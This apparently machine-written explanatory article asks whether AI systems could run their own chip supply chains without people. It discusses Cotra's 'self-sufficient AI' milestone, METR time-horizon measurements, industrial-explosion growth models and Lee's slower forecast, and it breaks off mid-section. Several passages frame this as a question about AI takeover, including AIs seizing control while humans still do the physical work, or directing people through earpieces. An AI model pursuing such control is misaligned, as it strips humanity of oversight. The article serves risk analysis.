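# Could AI systems build their own factories and supply chains? Robots, production and the evidence from autonomous military drones

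## What AI systems would need in order to do without human workers

An AI model such as Anthropic's Claude or the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until specialised computer chips in a data centre run it. People make those chips, generate the electricity and replace the parts that wear out. Researchers who study the long-run risks of AI ask whether machines could take over all of this work and how soon. They also ask whether AI systems could gain lasting control over human society against people's wishes, known as an AI takeover, before then.

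Suppose that every human vanished overnight and left all the machines intact. Electricity would probably fail first. Grid operators balance supply against demand from second to second, and coal and gas plants stop when their fuel stops arriving, so large parts of most grids would likely go dark within hours or days. A data centre has batteries for minutes and diesel generators for perhaps a few days. When its power fails, so does its cooling, and chips without cooling shut down almost at once. Where the power held out, such as next to a dam, equipment would still wear out. Pumps, fans and power supplies break all the time in a large data centre, and technicians replace them. After some years the chips would need replacing too. New ones come from chip factories, known as fabs, which use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. These machines need constant attention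 from specialists. Fabs also consume silicon wafers, gases, chemicals and metals. Those trace back to mines, including the specialised ones that yield quartz pure enough for chip-making, and ships, trucks and ports connect every step to the next.

Restarting the chain would be harder than keeping it going. A model whose data centre has lost power cannot direct repairs, so unless another site was still running, the machines would have to prevent the failure. Chip factories, or fabs, would be difficult to restart even with plenty of people available. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion between the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagined that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared while the machines and textbooks stayed. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to get the fabs working again, because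 much of what those employees know is tacit knowledge, which skilled workers use but nobody has written down.

### Self-sufficient AI

The standard term for a system that would pass this test is "self-sufficient AI", from Cotra's essay *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She defines it as a set of AI systems together with the physical infrastructure that supports them: the chips they run on, the industries that make and power those chips, and the robots that build and maintain those industries. The set is self-sufficient if, after every human had suddenly died, the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves until growth ran into hard physical limits.

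To do without human workers, AI systems would need robots that could repair and eventually replace power lines, buildings and machinery. They would also need to make more copies of themselves. For a while they could fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their code more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out, and growth would then require mines, wafers, fabs, new buildings and new power stations. Over longer periods, the AIs would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. A data centre with a solar farm and a warehouse of spare parts might keep running for years after humanity was gone, but it would still not count as self-sufficient because it would depend on supplies that people had left behind.

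Capability alone does not meet the definition either. In Cotra's example, AI could run power plants through robots, but people still build and maintain the plants. If everyone died, the AIs might not build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had proposed a similar milestone a year earlier, but his required only capability.

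Cotra regards the definition's dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects AI companies, fabs and fab equipment makers to race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, and she doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a lag of decades may agree with her entirely about what AI will be able to do but disagree about how firms behave and how fast they can build, and the definition makes that disagreement explicit.

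Cotra had another reason for wanting a new term. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and by the start of 2026 people were already arguing over whether existing models qualified. The claim that today's AI could keep running without humans is much harder to defend. Cotra still thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years.

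The milestone is clearly relevant to human extinction, since AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would also end their own existence. It is less closely tied to takeover. Cotra accepts that AI systems might seize and keep control while still depending on people for physical work, and in the conversation with Lee she suggested that weaker milestones may matter more for policy. One could ask, for instance, how many people a given population of AIs still needs, and whether those people must be experts or could follow instructions through an earpiece. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

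### Automation, teleoperation and autonomy

News reports use the word "autonomous" for several different arrangements, most of which still need a human worker. In a mine, for example, the conveyor belt that carries ore to the crusher is automated. It repeats a fixed routine, and if it jams, someone has to clear it. A loader that a worker steers from an office through its cameras is teleoperated. A person still does the work, from a distance, and the loader is useless if the radio link drops. A truck that drives itself to the crusher and steers around a parked vehicle on the way is autonomous within one task. A mine would be autonomous over the whole process if its machines chose where to dig, moved the ore, detected a worn bearing, ordered and fitted the replacement, and dealt with a flood that no one had planned for.

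Autonomous robots can be hard to tell from remotely operated ones. A video of a robot folding shirts looks much the same whether software or a hidden operator is moving the arms.

Machines that do one task autonomously also tend to need human workers around them. Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, but Cotra points out that they can only drive. Starship's delivery robots carry lunches along pavements, but they are still not everywhere six years after Lee first saw them work, and he lists the human labour of maintaining them among the likely reasons. He similarly expects factories to have specialised robots bolted to the floor and a person nearby who brings the parts, fixes the robots and unloads the self-driving truck.

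To be self-sufficient, AI systems would need to run whole processes without people, in every industry their chips depend on, all at the same time. Automating 99% of a process would be a great success for a business, but it may be of very little use for self-sufficiency, because the process stops when the person who did the remaining 1% is gone.

### How fast software and hardware are moving

Much of the argument is about speed, which writers on the subject usually express as a doubling time, the time a quantity such as yearly robot output takes to double. A quantity that starts at N and doubles every T years grows to N × 2^(t/T) after t years. With a doubling time of one year, a factory that makes 1,000 robots this year makes 2,000 next year, 4,000 the year after, and about a million a year in ten years. With a doubling time of 98 months, a little over eight years, it makes only about 2,300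 a year in ten years.

For software, the best-known measure is the time horizon published by METR, the nonprofit AI tester where Cotra now works. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, and rates their difficulty by how long they take a skilled human. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. METR (2026) found in January that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024.

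In May METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR could give only a lower bound because the model had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. Estimates in this range are uncertain anyway, since only five of the 31 tasks in METR's January set that take a person eight hours or longer had measured human times. The times for the rest were estimated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She did not take the number literally, but she still concluded that her forecast from two months before had been too cautious.

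Critics have questioned what the measure means as well as how precise it is. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph can't be read as a measure of general intelligence because the tasks cover only software development. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a model gets from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

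METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Models did less well at work that calls for judgment. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful,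 although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" and models of a year earlier clearly below it.

Results from everyday work inside the AI companies are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work) were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. So the task length at which agents succeed half the time is probably no more than a few hours on OpenAI's tasks, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

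Part of that gap may come from how the tasks are timed. Ramez Naam explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's times reflect a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. But he finds a larger gap at 80% reliability. The horizon on real tasks then shrinks to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts the figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and to about 9 minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Reliability matters a good deal for self-sufficiency because AI systems could not depend on a power station that runs correctly only half the time.

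Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work Claude "leads". EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) stresses that none of the work was fully autonomous. In the terms used above, Claude has a good deal of autonomy within tasks but does not yet run the whole process, even in software, which requires no physical work.

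Robot production has grown much more slowly than METR's horizon, which has doubled every 3.6 months. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 and that yearly output was doubling every 98 months.

However, one number measures how hard a task a model can do, while the other counts machines. The arms are also a mature product with settled demand, so their slow growth mostly reflects how many arms factories wanted to buy. Newer types, such as humanoid robots, are growing much faster from a tiny base. More fundamentally, after a breakthrough a company can copy a better model onto its existing chips almost instantly, but somebody has to build each additional robot out of parts.

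### The positions in dispute

People draw very different conclusions from this gap. Some, including Cotra, think capable AI would close it within years. The boldest version of this view predicts an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories and physical output keeps doubling over short periods. Others, including Lee, expect physical production to stay slow and to need human workers for decades. A third view is that the gap offers less protection than it seems to, because AI systems could take control while people were still doing the physical work.

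Military drones provide some of the best field evidence on these questions. Factories and workshops make them by the million under wartime pressure, which shows how quickly production of a simple robot can grow and which parts run short. Armies also use drones where jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. A drone that still reaches its target has done at least the last part of the job without remote control, while an enemy was trying to stop it. Few factory robots have to work under such difficult conditions. Drones provide little evidence about maintenance, though, because many of them explode on their first flight and never need repair.

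## The case that automated factories would multiply within a few years

A firm that built a new factory every year would soon run out of people to staff them, however well its products sold. The case for an industrial explosion begins with the idea that machines could remove this limit. If they could do every job in a factory, and in the mines and power stations that supply it, the economy could build more workers as well as more equipment, and each round of building would make the next one larger.

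*The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how automated factories might multiply. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and they call it a rough research note. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has since made a similar argument using data on what US industries buy from one another. Both analyses assume that AI can already do the work and estimate a doubling time of roughly a year.

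### Software first, then human workers, then robots

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to transform research and office work before it transforms factories. The tasks that matter most for improving AI cover a fairly narrow range, and plenty of documents and computer records show how people do them. Data on physical tasks are expensive to collect, and physical work involves many practical problems that never come up on a computer.

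They also expect physical growth to be slower once it starts. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They guess that the doubling time for robot technology is one to four years. They think a company with a perfect humanoid robot would still need years to make a million of them, because robots can't be copied like software.

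In the meantime, AI could direct human workers. People would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch what they did and advise them as they worked. It could also use the recordings to reorganise whole factories and to coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, which *The Industrial Explosion*, in the version posted to an online forum, expects within a few years. They get there by multiplying three factors:

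- Individual workers would become about twice as productive. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better organisation would give a factor of three, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- The number of manual workers would double as people whose office jobs had gone to AI took up physical work.

The product is 12, which they round to 10. That is probably too high, because the factors overlap. Top firms are productive partly because they hire good workers and own good machines, so part of their advantage is counted twice. Extra workers also need tools, materials and power before they can produce much. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on the full tenfold gain.

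Human workers can only become so efficient, so Davidson and Hadshar expect demand for more physical labour to fund robots that replace them. The change would be gradual, with people keeping the tasks they do best until robots are better at everything. A large collection of factories would reproduce as a whole by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Many early robots might be humanoid, because most existing equipment suits human bodies, but later designs would probably not be limited to that shape. Davidson and Hadshar also describe a final stage of microscopic machines that could multiply even faster.

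### Two rough estimates of the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast such a collection of factories could double. Both assume today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI that controls robots as well as people control their own bodies.

One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of that value takes the form of new factories, the stock can double in a year. For US manufacturing in 2022, the note takes its figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles the US national accounts: $2.6 trillion of value added and $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints billions, but US manufacturing is about a thousand times larger than that. The ratio is the same in either unit.)

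Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives about 2.1 years, the time manufacturers would need to produce as much capital as they already have. This assumes that the new factories produce nothing until all of them are finished. If each new machine started producing immediately, the stock would grow continuously at 2.6/5.4, or 48% a year, and would double in ln 2/0.48, or about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the stock wore out every year, growth would fall to 38% and doubling would take 1.8 years.

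Davidson and Hadshar start from the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of labour, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for both. They then suppose that very capable AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, bringing it to a year or less. Without this last step, which is a guess about systems that don't exist yet, the estimate stays near two years.

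The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that runs around the clock works three times as many hours, and the note assumes it would also be twice as productive as the average worker, so it does $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling time of five months is too short, mainly because of the factories. A robot's $100,000 price includes only a modest charge for the factory that makes it, because the maker can spread the cost of the building over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double every year, the maker would need to recover that cost in one year, and the charge would be ten times as high. With a two-year doubling time, it would be five times as high. A robot does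 $480,000 worth of work in two years, nearly five times its original price, and the factory accounts for only part of that price, so the robot could still earn more than it cost. Factories also take one to two years to build, and doubling in five months would require new ones within weeks.

These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers might halve the cost of a robot, which would bring the estimate back to about a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the factory figures. One reason for caution is that $240,000 is the value of a robot's work while robots are scarce. If robots multiplied much faster than the machines they operate, each additional robot would have less to do.

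The note's estimates are inconsistent. Both of its methods give about a year or less, but its closing summary says "a few years, rather than months or decades". The longer estimate fits the historical record better. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, and even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took around two years to double while demand was booming.

Growth could also speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on how quickly robots get cheaper as production rises, so they used figures from other industries. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the figure for the economy as a whole, and the first three took a year each, the number of robots would grow eightfold in three years.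 It would grow eightfold again in the next year and a half, and again in the nine months after that. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots.

### Binder's input-output model

Both estimates omit the supply chain. The $5.4 trillion of manufacturing capital excludes the mines and power stations that factories depend on, and much of manufacturers' output is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build anything. Binder deals with both problems by modelling the whole chain. His calculations are in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of technical posts from 2026, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains them for general readers.

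Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes the electricity and ore smelters use. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. The entries are in dollars, but Binder argues they are detailed enough to track physical quantities closely. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That result is impressive, but the economy Binder describes would differ from today's far more than the US economy changed between 1945 and 1950.

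In an economy that grows as fast as it can, each industry's output has three uses. Some of it is used up in making other goods, some replaces equipment that has worn out, and the rest adds new capacity. In symbols:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of an industry's output, the matrix A gives the materials and services the industry uses up, D gives the replacements it needs for worn-out equipment, and K gives the stock of equipment and buildings it must hold. The largest g that some mix of industries can sustain is called the von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out how to calculate it. The equation has no term for household consumption because it assumes that everything is reinvested.

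An invented economy with two industries shows how this works. One industry makes machines, and the other makes materials and power.

| | Machines | Materials and power |
|---|---|---|
| Output per year | $100 | $50 |
| Materials and power used per year | $40 | $10 |
| Stock of machines needed | $75 | $50 |

The two industries use $50 of materials and power a year, which is all that the economy makes. Together they need $125 of machines. If a tenth of those wear out every year, $12.50 of the $100 of new machines replaces them, and the remaining $87.50 expands the stock. The economy therefore grows by 70% a year (87.5/125) and doubles in about a year. Changing the mix would not help, because moving machines out of materials and into machine-making would leave the machine makers short of materials.

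Robots count as one more kind of machine. If replacing human workers raised the stock that each industry needs by a tenth, the total would rise to $137.50, growth would fall to 63%, and doubling would take 1.1 years. If instead households took half of the $87.50, growth would fall to 35% and doubling would take two years.

Binder does the same calculation for about 400 US industries, using tables from 2017. The table below shows his growth rates as doubling times in months. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it and adds one more.

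| Included in the calculation | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock shifts | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output consumed | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder thinks an economy run by robots would fall between the last two columns, since robots could work through the night but machines would still need to stop for cooling and maintenance. It would double in 9 to 14 months if its owners reinvested everything, or in 15 to 26 months with consumption included. At today's operating hours, doubling would take three years under the same assumptions, so much of the speed comes from running equipment for more hours.

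The calculation gives similar results for other rich countries. Across 18 of them, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom because of data problems, the average doubling time with free labour is 1.3 years. Germany has the longest, at 1.8 years.

In an economy growing this fast, construction would rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Because steel, buildings and machine tools would use far more of the economy's resources than robots, Binder expects robot production to affect the overall growth rate less than one might think.

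This also explains why today's economy takes decades to double, even though it uses much the same equipment. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would make little sense because there would be nobody to work in them.

### What would slow the growth

Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour. If it worked almost all the time, it would produce about $260,000 of value a year and pay for itself in six weeks. He says humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he expects mass production to lower the price because their parts resemble those of a car.

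His essay says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggest that it would. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing, the doubling time at today's operating hours rises from 1.2 years to 2.1, which is still very fast but considerably slower. The computing requirement could also be off by more than a factor of ten, since the estimate Binder uses for matching a human brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

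Construction delays slow growth because steel in a half-built factory produces nothing, and the faster the economy grows, the more output it loses by waiting. On average, materials wait for about half the construction period, because builders install some of them just before the factory opens. With round-the-clock shifts and no delays, Binder's economy doubles in about 11 months. If buildings tied up materials for an average of two years, doubling would take about 17 months. That is considerably slower, but delays alone don't stretch a doubling time of one year to ten.

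Metals would last for several doublings, at somewhat higher cost, but Binder calculates that building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. So he also models economies that run entirely on electricity from a single source. With nuclear power at the costs projected for 2030, the doubling time is 1.4 years. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, it is 1.5 years at 2030 costs and 1.9 years at 2023 costs.

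These energy figures leave out construction delays. The solar case also assumes too little storage, because four hours of batteries would not keep factories running all night. His estimate that a fossil-free economy would take closer to two years than one to double therefore seems reasonable, though it could take longer.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* examines the longer-term limit using the energy payback time, the time a power source needs to generate as much energy as it took to build. A power system cannot reproduce faster than this allows. With current technology, energy is the tightest constraint Binder finds. But today's solar panels contain a lot of material only to keep them working outdoors for decades, and an economy that doubled every few months could use thin panels built to last a year. Binder estimates that such a system, including storage, long-distance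 transmission and the factories that make it, could double in a few weeks. The design relies on types of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. He also concedes that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, might limit growth more than energy does.

**Consumption.** Binder calculates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if its owners reinvested half its output. He considers half a low figure because competition would push owners to reinvest more. Suppose two equally productive countries could each grow at 80% a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years. A country that feared its neighbour would have a strong reason to keep up. Binder similarly argues that a government that banned automated factories might see them built elsewhere. Countries might still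 agree to go slower, but we can't tell from an input-output table whether they would.

### Starting from today's economy

The von Neumann growth rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The real economy has too many shops and offices, too few machine tools and very few autonomous robots. Binder therefore built another model, with 71 industries, to work out how quickly the US could shift to the right mix.

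In the model, a planner divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity. If the planning horizon is long, the best strategy is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries and stay there for most of the period. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey does best to get onto the motorway early, even if it means a detour.

Under Binder's assumptions, electricity generation takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. It grows slowly because it is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of expensive equipment. Robot production starts from almost nothing and reaches tens of millions within a few years. Early in the boom, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive, and factories might even hire more people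 for a while.

A simpler calculation shows why the start takes years. Suppose the automated part of the economy could double every year on its own, and the ordinary economy invested another 10% of its annual output in the automated part. If $2 of capital produces $1 of output a year, the automated part would catch up with the ordinary economy in 3.9 years. If the ordinary economy invested only 1%, catching up would take 7.1 years. Cutting the investment by a factor of ten less than doubles the wait because most of the growth comes from the automated factories themselves.

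Even with an annual doubling time, the economy would take several years to double for the first time after AI learned to do all the work. Later doublings would come much faster.

### What the models assume

All of these estimates assume AI that can already do every physical task production requires, in mines, on building sites and in factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion* states this assumption explicitly. In it, Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. Binder accepts that they may be right, but calls their prediction "a claim about technology rather than economics".

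Binder does give reasons to expect the technology. An AI that could do every job people now do remotely would need spatial reasoning, real-time control and the ability to keep learning, and he argues that a system with those skills could operate machinery too. He also thinks existing hardware is good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots, so machines can do skilled work when something competent controls them.

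These examples show only that the right machine can do a particular difficult task under human control. Cheap, general-purpose machines might still be unable to do all the tasks in a copper mine or a chip factory, or might wear out too soon to be worth building. Remote control has mostly been used in places people could not go, where almost any cost was acceptable. Binder himself says that current AI systems are not close to the ability he assumes.

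The tables also omit what a chip factory's technicians have learned from years of running it, though they include the dollar value of its equipment. They average over many products in each industry, which could hide a shortage of one specialised machine. The model treats the US as a closed economy that would have to make everything it now imports. The tables cover only industries that employ people, so they contain no data on an industry running without workers.

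*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted. It listed regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation among the open questions. Binder has made real progress on the physical bottlenecks, at least those that appear in records of what firms buy. The other questions remain about as open as they were. Someone who reposted Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, to an online forum made much the same point, that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

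### Cotra's forecast

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that it might exist within five. Under the ten-year forecast, if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep running and growing for centuries.

Her forecast is a judgement rather than the output of a model. Unlike in Binder's calculation, AI would not need to double its industry every year to be self-sufficient, but it would have to do even the jobs that are too rare or awkward to be worth automating for profit.

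In her discussion with Lee, Cotra argued that robotics does not have to wait until AI research is finished, because companies are already trying to automate physical work and software at the same time. She also expects AI systems to become much more intelligent in general, which could help them acquire the tacit knowledge that Lee thinks would take decades to recover. She and Lee discussed two ways AI could acquire it. Companies could train AI on what experienced chip workers do, because automating that work would be profitable. Or the AI could become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

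The profit motive is strongest in chip-making. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, already can't supply as many as AI companies want, and Cotra expects growing pressure to build more chip factories. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but wasn't sure that a lack of workers was holding them back.

It is less clear who would automate the thousands of less profitable jobs further up the supply chain, but Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of them. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern as software. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised programs, and language models later learned coding, essay writing and conversation at about the same time from very broad training data. In physical work, factory robots and self-driving cars would be the specialised early stage. The comparison is reasonable, but language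 models could learn from text that people had already written, while much of the data for physical work has yet to be collected.

The number of robots matters too. Cotra spoke of thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots being made today, and of millions of bodies for an AI civilisation of reasonable size. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, manufacturers would have made about 2.5 million robots by the end of the eighth year. If it doubled every two years, the total would be only about 750,000 after ten years. Her ten-year forecast is therefore compatible with fairly slow improvement in AI or fairly slow growth in robot production, but probably not both.

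All of this assumes that the robots are useful. Cotra accepts that today's humanoids are not very useful, but she thinks this is mainly because of poor software rather than poor hardware. If she is right, better AI would make existing designs useful almost at once, and manufacturers could start scaling up production immediately. If the main problem is instead the robots' hands and sense of touch, the years of doubling can't begin until someone has built better ones. Cotra said she would want to learn more about robots' physical limits, particularly touch, to judge whether her forecast was on track.

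## The case that physical production will stay slow and need people

Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficient AI much later than Cotra does. In their discussion, which the magazine Asterisk published in June 2026, he gave it a less than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee described this as a strong intuition from years of writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Some growth economists have reached a similar view by modelling how a few jobs that machines can't do would hold back all the others.

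### From a working robot to a common one

Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that drives at four miles an hour, is about as simple as a useful robot can be. When Lee first saw one at work, he wrote that such robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but that hasn't happened. Lee isn't sure why, but apart from the human labour of maintenance, he suspects that making the robots reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, and that profits were too thin to pay for faster growth.

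Waymo had a harder task. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, but observers found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%, which meant cutting failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The technology now works, but Lee still expects that most taxis won't be driverless for years, because building factories and getting regulators' approval take time.

Two companies are a small sample, and other products, such as smartphones and solar panels, have spread much faster. Starship's slow growth may also be due more to the price of delivering a lunch than to the robots themselves. But profits still matter, because Cotra's definition includes only robots that somebody has built and put to work.

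Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots that are easy to repair. That is quite fast. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million in that time would take about 13 doublings, or one every 9 to 18 months. Davidson and Hadshar estimate about the same pace for automated factories. So Lee and Cotra disagree more about when there will be a good robot than about how quickly factories could multiply it. Lee's median of 50 years suggests that he expects the prototype to take 30 years or more, unless something other than robots is the last missing piece.

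Lee doubts that today's humanoids have good enough hands, but he gives at least as much weight to reliability and the cost of repair. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for 10 to 30 years in a wide range of conditions. He accepts that costs fall predictably once production is growing, but he doesn't think anyone could make money from a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week.

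Repairs would matter even more if robots had to do them. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours before it breaks down, and another robot needs 10 hours to fix it. Repairs then take up a tenth of all robot labour. If each repair takes 100 hours, repairs take up all of it, without counting the labour needed to make spare parts.

Lee thinks cheap, reliable humanoid robots could do most tasks even with clumsy hands, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. If the number of even mediocre humanoids rose sharply, he would conclude that self-sufficient AI might come relatively soon.

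Lee's 10 to 20% chance of "never" allows for the possibility that steel and plastic can't match a body that heals its own cuts. Aircraft outperform birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Lee doesn't hold this view strongly, and thinks enough smart AI would probably find some solution, though it might take decades. Cotra thinks AI systems might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Nobody has built such machines, so there is very little evidence about how long that would take.

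### The last 1% of the work

Even if robots improve quickly, Lee expects firms to keep some people. For most tasks, a specialised robot that is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid can already do 90% of the work. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of a job with such robots, hire someone for the rest and then scale up. By then they have little reason to replace that person, because the wage is a small part of the cost.

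Cotra asked whether an AI civilisation with millions of robots might need only a few thousand people. Lee said it would need more, because somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and move through crawl spaces to connect them. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, he argued, a person has to be at that mine. He first guessed that AI systems would need tens of millions of people, then said it could be millions or hundreds of millions.

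A rough calculation gives numbers of that size. If an economy employs a billion people and machines take over 99% of the work, the remaining 1% would still occupy ten million people. The true number would be higher, because someone needed for an hour a week at a mine in Chile can't spend the rest of the week working in a chip factory in Taiwan.

Lee does expect weaker milestones to come sooner. He thinks AI could in theory run a whole society at least a decade before robots could replace people, by having people wear cameras and follow instructions from earpieces. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

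Cotra agrees that humanoids might have to do the last part, but she would count any automation as progress, including robots bolted to the floor. She wants someone to map everything that AI production depends on and track how many people it still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. Lee would watch humanoids in particular, and if robots improved rapidly but firms bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role.

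### Weak links and economic growth

Economists call a task that holds back everything depending on it a weak link. The idea owes much to Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993, named after the rubber seals that became brittle and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, even though the rest of the shuttle was working. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the question is then which other factors will limit growth, however fast AI improves.

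Two Stanford economists have built a model of growth around this idea. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a fixed list of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Leaving out a general productivity term, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = (a₁Y₁^ρ + a₂Y₂^ρ + … + aₙYₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

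The weights a₁, a₂ and so on measure how important each task is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is well below one, which makes ρ negative and every task essential.

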